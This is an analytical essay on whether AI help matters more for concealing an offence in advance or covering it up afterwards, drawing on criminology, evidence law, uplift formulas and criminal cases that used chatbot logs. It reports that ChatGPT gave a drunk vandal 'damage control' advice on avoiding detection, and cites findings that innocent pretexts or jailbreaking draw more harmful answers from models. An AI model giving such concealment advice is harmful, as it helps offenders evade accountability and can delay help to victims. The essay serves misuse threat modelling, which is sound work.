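# Why AI help with covering up an offence may differ from AI help with concealing one in advance

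## Concealment before an offence and cover-up after it

Criminologists use the term "detection avoidance" for anything an offender does before, during or after an offence to escape identification or arrest. Chat logs in criminal cases have shown that some offenders now ask AI chatbots for help with it. How useful that help is may depend on when the offender asks. Before an offence, a person can still plan to leave little evidence. Afterwards, the evidence already exists, and the person is often frightened and short of time.

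Advance concealment means steps someone takes before an offence to keep it from being noticed or traced to them. A cover-up consists of steps taken after the offence to hide it, remove traces or mislead investigators. Criminologists have known this distinction for decades but have given it little weight. The book chapter *A continuing history of research into detection avoidance* cites a 1992 definition by Davies, who studied sexual assault, that covers both preventing evidence from arising and destroying it later. The chapter also cites a 2008 definition by Turvey that covers acts "before, during or after an offense" that obscure the offender's identity, the offender's link to the crime or the crime itself. Researchers who count such behaviour therefore often give one figure for both phases.

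### Uplift, baseline and threat model

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the best other help available to them. What the same person could achieve without AI, for example with a search engine or an accomplice, is the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

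The comparison group keeps web search and other ordinary tools. U is 1 if AI added nothing and 5 if people did five times as well with it as without it. If people could do nothing without AI, the denominator is zero and U goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself.

When the task is avoiding detection, the ratio U can be a poor guide to how many more offenders escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success means staying undetected for a year. Help that raises an offender's chance of success from 2% to 4% has a U of 2 and lets two more offenders in every hundred escape. Help that raises it from 50% to 75% has a U of only 1.5 but lets 25 more escape. U can also fall below 1, since bad advice may leave a person worse off than no advice. Partly for that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids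 "uplift" as a main label, since the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the baseline to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs before AI adds any. The number of rungs depends on circumstances as well as skill, so someone with a month to read and ask around has a higher baseline than the same person with an hour.

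A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI could help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks AI companies to name the actor, the stages of the attack and its likely impact, and to identify the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), point out that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which benefit from a model, and that existing tools may serve a bad actor better. Concealing an offence in advance and covering it up afterwards are different tasks in that chain, but published tests rarely separate them. Some tests look at the ability to plan, such as the one that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues,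 2026) proposes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From intention to trial

A crime is one event in a longer process, with decisions leading up to it and an aftermath. Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, made this point using the idea of a script from cognitive science. People know how to behave in a restaurant because they know the sequence of entering, ordering, eating and paying, and offenders have sequences too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end*, a guide for police analysts, also describes a coarser split into precursors, transaction and aftermath. Six stages are useful for following the evidence: intention, preparation, act, discovery, investigation and trial.

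A person who only intends to commit an offence usually leaves no evidence, unless they have told someone, written something down or typed a question into a search engine or chatbot. Preparation leaves more evidence, such as purchases, messages and unusual access to records. All of this evidence arises before the intended harm, when the offender could still avoid creating it and anyone who finds it might still stop the offence, which is called interdiction.

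The act creates most of the remaining evidence. *The Sydney Declaration* (Roux, Bucht and colleagues, 2022), a statement of principles for forensic science, holds that every activity leaves physical or digital traces. Some stay at the scene and others leave with the offender. This is a founding assumption of the discipline that nobody has measured across all crimes, and a trace is useful only once someone finds it and interprets it correctly. But if the principle is even roughly right, a planner can hope to leave fewer traces, or traces that lead nowhere, but not to leave none, and can prevent them only until the act is over.

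An offence may be discovered within seconds, or never. Ferguson and McKinley (2019), in *Detection avoidance and mis/unclassified, unsolved homicides in Australia*, searched coronial data for killings that the authorities had at first misclassified or left unclassified. They found a small number that were later identified as homicides, and expect this to be an undercount because researchers can't count the cases that stay hidden. Until the offence is discovered, the offender can act without investigators watching. Evidence also decays during this time even if nobody tampers with it. Roux and colleagues count elapsed time as a cause of lost information, whether physical, digital or in people's memories.

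Once an investigation begins, the police collect the evidence that has survived. New evidence keeps arising because a cover-up leaves its own traces, such as a false statement to a detective. By the time of the trial, most of the evidence is fixed, and testimony is the main addition still to come.

### Five differences between the phases

A bookkeeper may spend months preparing to steal from an employer, while a driver who hits a parked car and drives off has perhaps an hour to decide what to do next.

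| | Bookkeeper, before the fraud | Driver, after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Months | About an hour |
| State of mind | Mostly calm | Shock or fear, sometimes drink |
| Planning | Chooses the method and the moment | Reacts to what has happened |
| Turning back | Can drop the plan | Can still report the collision |
| Evidence | Mostly does not exist yet | Damage, witnesses, camera footage |

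Both cases are invented, but they can be checked against real ones. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. *Understanding and preventing hit-and-run driving* (Hopkins and Chivers, 2017) draws on a survey of 695 British drivers convicted of failing to stop or report, and on interviews with 52 of them. Both sources cover only offences that were discovered, so they leave out the people who hid theirs best.

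The bookkeeper has more time than the driver, even after the stealing starts. The median fraud in ACFE's collection ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, not counting any preparation. In that time, a bookkeeper can read, ask colleagues innocent-sounding questions and correct mistakes. The driver can do little of this in an hour, and many real drivers decided to leave the scene within moments.

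Drivers' states of mind varied more than the table suggests. *Hit-and-run*, a fuller account of the same interviews published by Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, quotes a man who drove into a police car at a roadblock and "didn't have time to even think". But Hopkins and Chivers classed only seven of the 52 drivers as panickers. Another ten had weighed up the consequences and left deliberately, and sixteen thought the collision too trivial to report or were unsure of the rules. So not everyone panics in the aftermath. However, the drivers gave these accounts long after the event and had reasons to make themselves look better. None of the collisions had killed a pedestrian, and worse collisions may well produce more panic.

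Planning lets the bookkeeper choose the method, timing and records, and so partly choose what evidence will ever exist. Hopkins and Chivers note that drivers rarely plan the collision that forces the decision on them. Some evidence suggests that planning and precaution go together. In *Cleaning Up Your Act*, Beauregard and Bouchard (2010) examined 222 rapes committed by men later held in Canadian prisons. Offenders who had in some way selected a target took more forensic precautions, while those who were drunk or on drugs took fewer. Even so, the offenders were inconsistent in their precautions. It is unclear how far these findings on sexual violence apply to fraud or traffic offences.

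The bookkeeper who turns back in time has stolen nothing. The driver has already damaged the parked car and committed an offence by leaving, but can still avoid a second offence by reporting the collision. As Hopkins and Chivers set out the British rules, a driver who has not exchanged details at the scene must report the collision to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours at most. Just over one in ten of the surveyed drivers eventually turned themselves in. One in five told the researchers they would have reported the incident had they known that failing to report it would bring penalty points. If they are right about themselves, a correct answer to a question about the law would have led them to report it.

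Evidence is where the two positions lie furthest apart. Before the first false entry, the records that could convict the bookkeeper do not exist. The driver's problem is already out in the world and largely in other people's hands. In 54% of the surveyed cases, the police traced the driver because a pedestrian or another motorist had noted the registration number; cameras accounted for about one in ten. Nothing the driver does in the next hour alters what a passer-by has written down. (These are shares of the drivers whom the police caught, and say nothing about how many got away.)

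### Four kinds of actor

The bookkeeper is a planner, an offender who decided on the offence and prepared for it beforehand. The driver is an improviser, who had no plan for avoiding detection when the offence happened. An improviser may still have had a reason to run before anything went wrong. Some of the drivers in the MIB interviews had no valid insurance or should not have been driving, so they knew at once what they stood to lose.

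Plans also fail. Cornish stresses that a crime depends on settings, victims, accomplices and tools all being in place, and that the lack of any of them can interrupt it. If the bookkeeper's employer announces a surprise audit, the bookkeeper faces a deadline like the driver's and is probably as nervous, but still knows the accounts better than the auditor does. Any traces left by the months of preparation are now evidence of intent. The bookkeeper doesn't fit well into a threat model that sorts people only into planners and improvisers, but may have the most pressing reason to ask for help.

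The remaining actor is an organisation that hides an incident, such as a company that keeps quiet about a data breach or a dangerous fault. It has lawyers, money and specialist staff, so it is already well equipped to hide an incident without AI. But many people in it know what happened. In ACFE's cases, 43% of frauds came to light through tips, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An organisation hiding its own secret presumably runs a similar risk. ACFE also found that, among victim organisations that did not refer a fraud to the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Those organisations were victims, and keeping a theft private is often lawful, so the figure is evidence of why organisations prefer silence but little evidence of how many hide offences of their own.

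### Where before and after run together

A planner can prepare the cover-up in advance. Cornish breaks professional car theft into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. The thief hides the car after taking it, but planned to do so beforehand. Whether the hiding counts as planning or cover-up therefore depends on whether it is classified by when it was thought out or when it was done. For AI help, it is useful to record both when the person got the advice and when they acted on it. Someone who asks in March how to behave after a theft in June has time to think calmly.

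Other incidents have no single moment that divides before from after. Leaving the scene of a collision is both an offence and an attempt to avoid detection. A long fraud is even harder to divide, because a bookkeeper's false entry can hide May's theft and make June's possible. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment. Offenders had created false physical documents in 39% of cases and destroyed or withheld genuine ones in 19%, but the published figures don't show whether these acts came before or after the thefts.

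The harm in such cases also keeps growing until someone discovers the incident, as it does with an unnoticed intrusion into a computer network. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Some of that gap may exist because owners and executives steal faster than ordinary staff and go undetected for longer. But helping a bookkeeper hide last month's theft usually also gives them another month to steal.

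## Three views of when AI help matters more

Suppose an AI company could refuse concealment advice to the bookkeeper or to the driver, but not to both. One view is that refusing the bookkeeper would prevent more harm, because help matters most before the evidence exists. Another is that refusing the driver would prevent more, because the driver has no other source of help. A third view is that the choice is a false one, because what people expect to happen after an offence affects whether they commit it. Criminologists, lawyers, economists and threat analysts have argued for parts of these views, mostly without AI in mind. Writers cited in support of a view do not necessarily hold it.

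*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004), which predates chatbots, directly compares interfering with evidence early, close to the conduct that may lead to a lawsuit, with interfering late, when the lawsuit is under way or imminent. Keeping evidence out of court takes less effort early on, but nobody can tell yet which evidence will matter. The person knows much more later, but by then copies have spread. The article is about American civil litigation and assumes a calculating person with no scruples. It also separates early from late by the lawsuit, not the conduct, so some of the early interference is already cover-up. Still, each half of the trade-off supports one of the first two views.

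### Help beforehand matters more

An offender who prevents evidence from forming doesn't have to remove it later. Sanchirico explains that documents are hard to remove because people copy them, others copy the copies, and employees keep private files their employer doesn't know about. During the Wall Street investigations of Ivan Boesky and Michael Milken, Boesky ordered the destruction of ledgers that his secretary had already copied without his knowledge. The copies became key evidence for the prosecution.

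A planner also has time, so the bookkeeper can check a chatbot's answer against other sources and discard bad advice before relying on it. Time and composure may also help in getting an answer at all. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen AI models series of questions about three kinds of fraud. Answers scored on average 1.2 points higher on a six-point scale of useful information when the questions came under an innocent pretext than when the criminal purpose was explicit. Some users try jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) raises the possibility that this takes more time than the answer saves, and the bookkeeper could spare an evening for it while the driver could not.

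The largest difference is that exposing a plan can prevent the offence, while exposing a cover-up comes too late for that. Criminal courts have reasoned similarly about human helpers. In *People v. Cooper* (1991), the California Supreme Court considered a getaway driver whose companions had knocked down an 89-year-old shopper and taken his wallet. The majority reasoned that a person who decides to help only after every act of the robbery has ended cannot facilitate it, and only makes it less likely that the robbers will face justice. Federal law also treats the earlier help as more serious. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, anyone who aids or counsels an offence is punishable as though they had committed it, while an accessory after the fact generally faces at most half the offender's maximum sentence.

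These rules rank how blameworthy each kind of help is, and they are poor evidence of how many offenders each kind lets escape. *Cooper* also complicates this view. The California Supreme Court treated the robbery as still in progress while the robbers were carrying the wallet to a place of temporary safety, so a driver who joined then was aiding the robbery itself. It upheld the conviction. If the same reasoning applies to a fraud that is still running, advice on hiding last month's theft is partly advice given in advance.

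Some evidence suggests that people who misuse AI want help with preparation most. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Users sought help with developing malware or other capabilities in 69% of the accounts, and with moving through a network after breaking in in 6.5%. But how often people ask for a kind of help is weak evidence of how much difference it makes, since they may ask most often about things they could have managed anyway. The sample was also limited to accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, and the categories don't cover what attackers do once a victim has discovered them.

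The main objection is that planners already have good sources, so AI adds less. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, 67.5% of answers gave no more than a web search would have. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because the figure includes refusals, which reveal little about what help a model could have given. The researchers also relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find instead of running the searches, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Avoiding detection was only one of the six stages tested, and the overall figure may not hold for it.

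A second objection comes from the other half of Sanchirico's trade-off. A planner has to guess which traces will matter, and Sanchirico shows with a simple model how much that guess can cost. Suppose that misconduct can produce twenty pieces of damaging evidence:

- If a court accepts only the single best piece, the offender needs to eliminate just that one.
- If it accepts the ten best and requires any five, an offender who has produced all ten must eliminate six.
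- If it accepts all twenty and requires any ten, the number rises to as many as eleven.

Real courts accept many kinds of evidence, so they are closer to the last case than to the first. A planner who prepares thoroughly for one kind of evidence may therefore gain very little. Sanchirico compares the effect to a queen whose guards send out several identical coaches, so that an assassin has to attack them all. An AI model that could predict which evidence investigators would use would weaken this objection, because the planner would no longer be guessing.

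### Help afterwards matters more

The driver has no plan and nobody safe to ask. A friend can make a cover-up easier, but then knows what happened, may commit a crime by helping, and may later talk. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes how American law uses immunity, plea agreements and rewards for informants to encourage such helpers to inform on the person they helped. These incentives don't work on a chatbot, although the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation. A chatbot is also available at any hour and can respond to the details of a particular collision, whereas a search engine mostly returns general pages.

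Someone covering up an offence afterwards has details to respond to. The driver knows where the collision took place, who was watching and what is broken, whereas the bookkeeper is guessing about an investigation that may never happen. This side of the 2004 trade-off favours late help, because a person can better tell which evidence matters as the investigation gets closer.

Late help can also keep people from dealing with the harm itself. Sanchirico describes the choice people face in a crisis between correcting the problem and covering it up, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. According to the US government, Andersen told its Enron team to prioritize complying with its document policy, which meant mass shredding, while the team was already struggling with Enron's accounting problems. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, but the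 Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury instructions were too broad. Now suppose that the driver has hit a pedestrian instead of a parked car, and spends ten minutes asking a chatbot how to avoid blame while nobody calls an ambulance. The advice can do serious harm even if it doesn't help the driver escape blame.

Supporters of this view can overstate how low the baseline is. Someone who knows nothing about avoiding detection may still escape because there was no witness or because the police have more urgent work, and unsolved homicides suggest that this happens even with the gravest crimes. The driver also has a search engine, and perhaps a lawyer. Sanchirico quotes a brief in which American defence lawyers said that preventing the government from developing evidence against a client was, within the law, a proper goal. But few lawyers can be reached at three in the morning,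 and none may lawfully help to destroy evidence for an investigation. So the baseline chance of getting quick, specific and unlawful advice is probably low, though the baseline chance of escaping could be a good deal higher.

The objection to the second view is that advice cannot undo most of the evidence, such as a registration number that a passer-by has noted, and that frightened people use advice badly. Tampering with evidence late also leaves new traces, which, as Sanchirico points out, are still fresh when the investigators arrive. If the investigators find these traces, they have evidence of a guilty conscience in addition to any earlier evidence.

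Sanchirico argues that lying undetected takes at least as much work as detecting a lie, even though lying needs no access to the evidence. The liar has to anticipate every person and record that could contradict the story. In the interview, the liar answers from memory without having seen the questions, and has to remember each improvised answer to avoid contradicting it later. The questioner can follow up on any hesitation, use software to check answers against earlier ones, and hand over to a colleague when tired. A chatbot could help someone rehearse a story, but it normally couldn't help them during the interview. Sanchirico argues from how interviews work and does not measure how often liars fail. The argument applies less to an offender whom nobody questions.

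### One definition, different inputs

The first two views do not need different definitions of uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats it as a difference in risk, which here means the risk with the AI model minus the risk without it. For concealment, a simple version is:

extra escapes = n × a × (p₁ − p₀)

Here n is the number of people who ask for help in a given phase, and a is the share who get a usable answer and act on it. Their chance of escaping is p₀ without AI and p₁ after acting on the advice. The invented figures below show how two people could apply this formula to 1,000 requests in each phase and reach opposite conclusions.

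| | Help before the offence | Help after the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on the first view | 1,000 × 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 100 | 1,000 × 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 10 |
| Inputs on the second view | 1,000 × 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.60) = 20 | 1,000 × 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 80 |

Both rows use the same poor baseline for the improviser, 5%, and the same assumption that half the planners get and use an answer. In the second row, however, the planner already does well without AI, so AI can add little. The improviser is twice as likely as in the first row to get and use the advice, and the advice works much better.

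Counting escapes leaves out how much harm each one does. An undetected plan can lead to an offence that someone would otherwise have stopped, whereas an undetected cover-up usually leaves past harm unpunished. Even with the second row's inputs, help beforehand would do more damage overall if each of the 20 escapes did more than four times as much harm as each of the 80. That could easily be true of a planned mass poisoning but is much less likely for shoplifting. The gap also narrows when the harm is continuing, because a successful cover-up then leads to further losses. A person could therefore accept every number in the second row and still worry more about planners.

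The assumption of equal numbers of requests is also only for convenience. If ten frightened people ask for help for every one who plans ahead, the difference in numbers strongly favours the second view, regardless of the quality of the advice.

### The phases cannot be weighed apart

The third view is that the number of offenders isn't fixed, as all of these calculations assume, because people who expect to get away with an offence are more willing to commit one. On this view, the prospect of help with a cover-up has an effect before the offence, even if nobody asks for that help until later.

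Economists of crime have developed the argument furthest. In the standard theory, the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it deter people from crime. Sanchirico adds the offender's efforts to avoid detection. These weaken deterrence by making punishment less likely, but they also take time and money, which makes the crime less attractive. A rational offender makes the effort only if the expected reduction in punishment outweighs the time and money spent, so on balance avoidance weakens deterrence.

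In one of Sanchirico's examples, a witness's honest answers would raise the chance of a $100,000 penalty by ten percentage points, an expected cost of $10,000. Preparing the witness for $5,000 would remove that risk, so the offender pays for it and saves $5,000. If an AI model could do the same job for $500, the chance of escape would be the same as with the expensive help, but the crime would cost $4,500 less. If there were no other risks, a cost of $5,000 would deter someone who stood to gain $3,000, but a cost of $500 would not. A test that measured only whether AI improved the chance of escape would find no uplift here.

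The argument also depends on people's expectations, which may be wrong. A bookkeeper may steal because they trust a chatbot to get them out of trouble, and discover only later that its advice is worthless, but the employer has still lost the money. On this view, even poor cover-up advice can cause offences if people expect it to work.

An offender who cannot get help in one phase may put more effort into the other. Some critics of American law have said that by penalising late tampering with evidence, it merely encourages people to tamper earlier. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* examines the general problem that the authorities can punish some kinds of avoidance but not others. Deterring the punishable kinds does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall or deter the main crime. An AI company that refused only cover-up questions might see a similar shift towards planning,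 at least among people who were able to plan.

Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that harsher punishment or stricter enforcement does not necessarily deter crime if offenders can respond by investing more in avoidance. Tabbach and Nussim (2008), in *Controlling Avoidance*, find that crime and avoidance are generally complements, so they rise and fall together. They suggest that holding third parties such as lawyers and accountants liable may work better than punishing the offender's avoidance after the fact, because it restricts the supply of help in advance. A company that provides an AI model is arguably such a third party, although the paper dates from 2008 and its examples are professionals who can recognise what a client is doing.

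All of this theory assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, and the obvious objection is that improvisers did not. The driver did not consider what a chatbot might say before hitting the parked car. If expected help did not influence the collision, n does not depend on what happens afterwards, and the phases can again be weighed separately.

A limited reply is that the uninsured drivers in the British interviews had chosen a risk before they had an accident, and a person who expects to get away with leaving the scene may be readier to drive uninsured. But many people may not think that far ahead, and the reply doesn't apply to someone who kills in a sudden rage. The third view is most plausible for planners and for people who have already escaped once. How far it should change a threat model depends on how many offenders fall into those groups.

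### The questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

- Does cleaning up work once evidence exists? If it rarely does, p₁ stays close to p₀ for the improviser however good the advice is, and the second view loses most of its force. If unprepared offenders often succeed without any help, p₀ is higher than the second view assumes, which also leaves less for AI to add.

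- Can people under stress use advice? This affects a, the share who manage to act on what they are told. Fear may cause people to misread an answer or skip half of it. But a frightened person might also gain more than a calm one from having a single clear next step.

- Does asking create evidence? A planner's questions can reveal intent while there is still time to stop the offence. An improviser's questions can show what the person knew and when. If investigators regularly obtain chat logs, p₁ could fall below p₀, and the advice would leave the person worse off than silence. It matters which group this affects more.

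- How do AI models respond in each phase? Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, found that models helped more often with deceptive excuses for unlawful acts than with requests to advance them. That favours the second view a little, but the two categories only roughly match before and after, and newer models may behave differently.

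- Does expecting to escape change what people do? If it has no effect, the third view fails and the choice is between the other two. If the effect is large, some of the harm from cover-up advice consists of offences that people would not otherwise have committed, and a count of successful cover-ups will miss it.

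## What chat logs from criminal cases show

Investigators have begun to recover chatbot conversations, so real cases can help show whether asking for help creates evidence. In a *Washington Post* review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases over two years, some of them civil, that cited chatbot logs. Three American criminal cases are useful to compare because the questions to the chatbot came at different times. One defendant has pleaded guilty to vandalism. The other two face murder charges and had not gone to trial as of the latest reports, from May and June 2026, so the accounts of their cases below are largely prosecutors' allegations.

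### A vandal who asked ten minutes afterwards

In the early hours of 28 August 2025, Ryan Schaefer, a 19-year-old student at Missouri State University, left a party drunk and damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot, breaking windshields, mirrors and wipers and denting hoods. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* (2025) quotes a local report of the police statement, which gives most of the times for that night.

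| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025, 2:49 a.m. | Schaefer's phone is near the parking lot |
| About 3:37 a.m. | The damage ends |
| 3:47 a.m. | He sends ChatGPT his first message |
| 4:04 a.m. | The phone is near his apartment |
| About 4:30 a.m. | He tells ChatGPT he is home |
| 29 September 2025 | Police question him and take his phone |
| Within days | Police arrest him for felony property damage |
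| July 2026 | A judge sentences him after a guilty plea |

The conversation lasted about an hour. Schaefer described smashing the cars, asked whether he would go to jail and wanted to know if there was "any way they could know it was me". Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) describes ChatGPT's replies, drawing on a 30-page log. ChatGPT first told him that the damage was serious, then turned to what it called "damage control". It advised him to keep quiet and stay away from the scene, and pointed out that he did not have to explain himself to the police. It also told him he might not be caught if nobody identified him and no camera had a clear picture.

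Little of this took special knowledge. A defence lawyer would have given Schaefer the advice about the police, and most friends could have helped with the rest. But a friend might not have given him an hour of attention at four in the morning. When Schaefer wrote that he was back in his apartment eating mozzarella sticks, ChatGPT replied that this was the safest place he could be.

Early reports described the replies quite differently. According to the police statement, ChatGPT had urged Schaefer to "seek help", and The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* reported only that it had responded with tips about what could happen if he was caught. The advice on avoiding detection became widely known a year later, along with the full log. Police and prosecutors write summaries to show what a suspect did, so these summaries tend to be poor evidence of how an AI model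 replied.

The police had a good deal on Schaefer before they read any of it. Photos of the suspect had gone around the campus. The radio station 97X reported that a witness had identified him, and that he had admitted to this witness that he had smashed a windshield on his way home. When the police questioned him a month after the damage, he denied involvement. Officers then showed him surveillance footage, according to a Smoking Gun report reproduced in Slashdot's *Cops* (2025). He conceded that the person in it resembled him, and agreed to let them search his phone. Investigators also matched his shoes to prints on several of the cars, and the phone's location data put him at the lot. (The Independent places the phone search after the arrest, but both the Smoking Gun and the *Washington Post* place it before.)

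So the log helped the police charge Schaefer, though it did not lead them to him. Waldvogel and De Vynck, who cite the police report and the warrant, write that the police arrested him on the basis of his statements in the chat. It is hard to tell how much those statements added to the evidence from the witness, the shoes and the location data, because he pleaded guilty and no jury weighed them. The judge gave him five years of probation and 200 hours of community service, with a curfew and a ban on alcohol.

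He also made poor use of ChatGPT's advice that he did not have to explain himself to the police and its warning that messages could become evidence. He talked to the police anyway and gave them his password and his phone, which still had the conversation on it.

### Messages before an emergency call

On 5 February 2026, emergency services answered a call to a house near Chattanooga, Tennessee, where someone was reportedly performing CPR, and found Gabriella Perpetuo, 29, dead. Prosecutors charged her partner Darron Lee, a former professional American football player, with first-degree murder and with tampering with or fabricating evidence.

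At a hearing in March, prosecutors displayed dozens of messages between Lee and ChatGPT. The Associated Press reported that the messages began on 4 February, the day before the emergency services arrived. In them, Lee allegedly asked what to do about Perpetuo's injuries and what the signs of a fall are, before he called for help. Law & Crime's *'Meh, ice it.'* quotes prosecutors telling the court that he had used ChatGPT "as a legal adviser, as a defense attorney". In their view, Lee had already killed Perpetuo and was working out what to do next.

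The messages did not admit wrongdoing, so they can be read in a way more favourable to the defence. Someone who finds a partner hurt, and doesn't know how it happened, might also ask about injuries and falls. But prosecutors can point to the delay before the emergency call and to the autopsy. The autopsy listed 12 injuries, including fractures and stab wounds, according to AP's *Ex-NFL linebacker Darron Lee indicted on murder charge in death of partner* (2026).

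A grand jury indicted Lee for murder in June 2026, and prosecutors dropped the tampering charge at the same time. The district attorney, Coty Wamp, said they wanted to focus on the more serious charge, which carries a life sentence, and had not yet decided whether to seek the death penalty. Asking a chatbot a question is not in itself tampering, but a jury may still treat the question as a sign of what the person knew, so evidence about a suspected cover-up can end up supporting the main charge.

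If the prosecution is right, Lee asked the chatbot after the act but before anyone else knew about it. If Perpetuo was still alive then, the worst effect of the conversation may have been that it delayed getting her help, as with the driver who consults a chatbot before anyone calls an ambulance.

### Questions on both sides of a disappearance

Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, disappeared on 16 April 2026. Prosecutors have charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, 26, with two counts of first-degree premeditated murder. He allegedly put questions to ChatGPT both before and after the disappearance, according to court documents described in Levenson's CNN article *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*.

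| Date in 2026 | Event or alleged question |
|---|---|
| 13 April | What happens if a person is in a garbage bag in a dumpster, followed by "How would they find out" |
| Days before 16 April | Whether he could keep a gun at home without a license, and whether a car's identification number could be changed |
| 16 April | The two students disappear |
| 19 April | Whether his neighbors would hear his gun, and whether anyone had survived a sniper's bullet to the head |
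| 23 April | "What does missing endangered adult mean" |
| 24 April | Searchers find Limon's body |
| 25 April | Prosecutors file the chat history in court |

Before the disappearance, ChatGPT replied that a question sounded dangerous. Levenson links this reply to the question about the garbage bag, while AP links it to the questions about the car and the gun. Neither account describes any concealment advice from ChatGPT. The case is therefore evidence that people may ask ChatGPT questions both before and after an offence, but not that the answers helped. In early May, Abugharbieh was in jail without bond and had not entered a plea, and officials had not confirmed whether a second set of remains was Bristy's.

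The early questions are also the only ones in these three cases that someone could have acted on in time. If the dates in the affidavit are right, the first came three days before the disappearance.

### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

People asked computers such questions long before chatbots. In 2025 a jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife, Ana, after prosecutors showed it his Google searches. He had looked for ways to dispose of a body and typed "can you be charged with murder without a body". His case gives a rough baseline for what an offender could ask without AI and what investigators could later recover.

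An offender like Schaefer could get help more easily from a chatbot than from a search engine, and the help was more personal, but it was hardly more expert. The replies reporters have quoted from his log don't go far beyond what an ordinary search would have found.

Investigators seem to gain more. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a log makes a person's thinking plain because it contains the background they gave and the whole exchange. A search query is often only a few words long. In the trials of Karen Read, a Massachusetts woman whom prosecutors accused of killing a Boston police officer, much attention went to what a witness meant by searching for how long it takes to die in the cold. Schaefer's messages needed no such interpretation, because he named the university's parking lot and wrote that he had smashed cars.

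A chatbot can respond only to details the person types in, so someone who wants more useful help covering up an offence will probably have to reveal more about it. A bookkeeper planning a fraud can ask about accounting controls in general terms and reveal less, at least until the questions become specific.

Search histories can also seriously damage a defendant, as Walshe's explicit searches did. But his queries were themselves incriminating, whereas a chatbot user may include incriminating details as background to an otherwise innocent question about the law.

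### How investigators obtain the logs

The simplest way for police to get chat logs is to search the suspect's phone. In the United States, people can generally refuse a search unless the police have a warrant, but Price says that most people consent, as Schaefer did.

Police with a warrant can search a suspect's devices without consent. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under federal investigation for fraud and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about possible defence strategies. Investigators found the conversations on his devices. Heppner argued that legal privilege protected them, as it protects what a client tells a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's own lawyers had not asked him to consult it. In May a jury convicted him of securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges. People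 can lawfully ask how to defend themselves, so they can expose their thinking to prosecutors without asking for help with a cover-up.

Investigators can also ask the company for user data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That number is tiny compared with the millions of questions Americans ask chatbots every day, which suggests that the police mostly ask about people they already have reason to investigate.

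An AI model that runs on a person's own device closes this second route, because no company holds the conversation or can raise an alarm about it. The first route stays open, since a conversation with a local model can still leave a record on the device, which is where Schaefer's and Heppner's conversations both came from. Setting up a local model also takes some time and forethought, so a planner is more likely to have one ready than a drunk student walking home. Local models therefore probably reduce the risk of asking for help more for planners than for improvisers, though these cases don't test that.

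### What a question can prove

A question asked before an offence can be evidence of premeditation. If Abugharbieh did ask about a person in a garbage bag on 13 April, and meant it seriously, that would suggest he was thinking about a killing three days before his roommate vanished. A question asked on 19 April, after the disappearance, would be much less direct evidence of premeditation.

Questions asked after an offence can show that someone knew about it before the police did, or feared blame for it, and a detailed message can also identify the offender. These questions are weaker evidence of what the person intended at the time, because someone who has caused a death by accident may be just as frightened as a murderer.

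How far any question should move a jury depends on how much likelier a guilty person is to ask it than an innocent person in the same position. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(question | guilty) / P(question | innocent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people in some situation would ask a particular question. Guilty people are then 1.5 times as likely to ask it, so learning that someone asked it should multiply the odds of their guilt by 1.5, which is a small change. If 5% of guilty people and one innocent person in 10,000 would ask it, the odds should be multiplied by 500.

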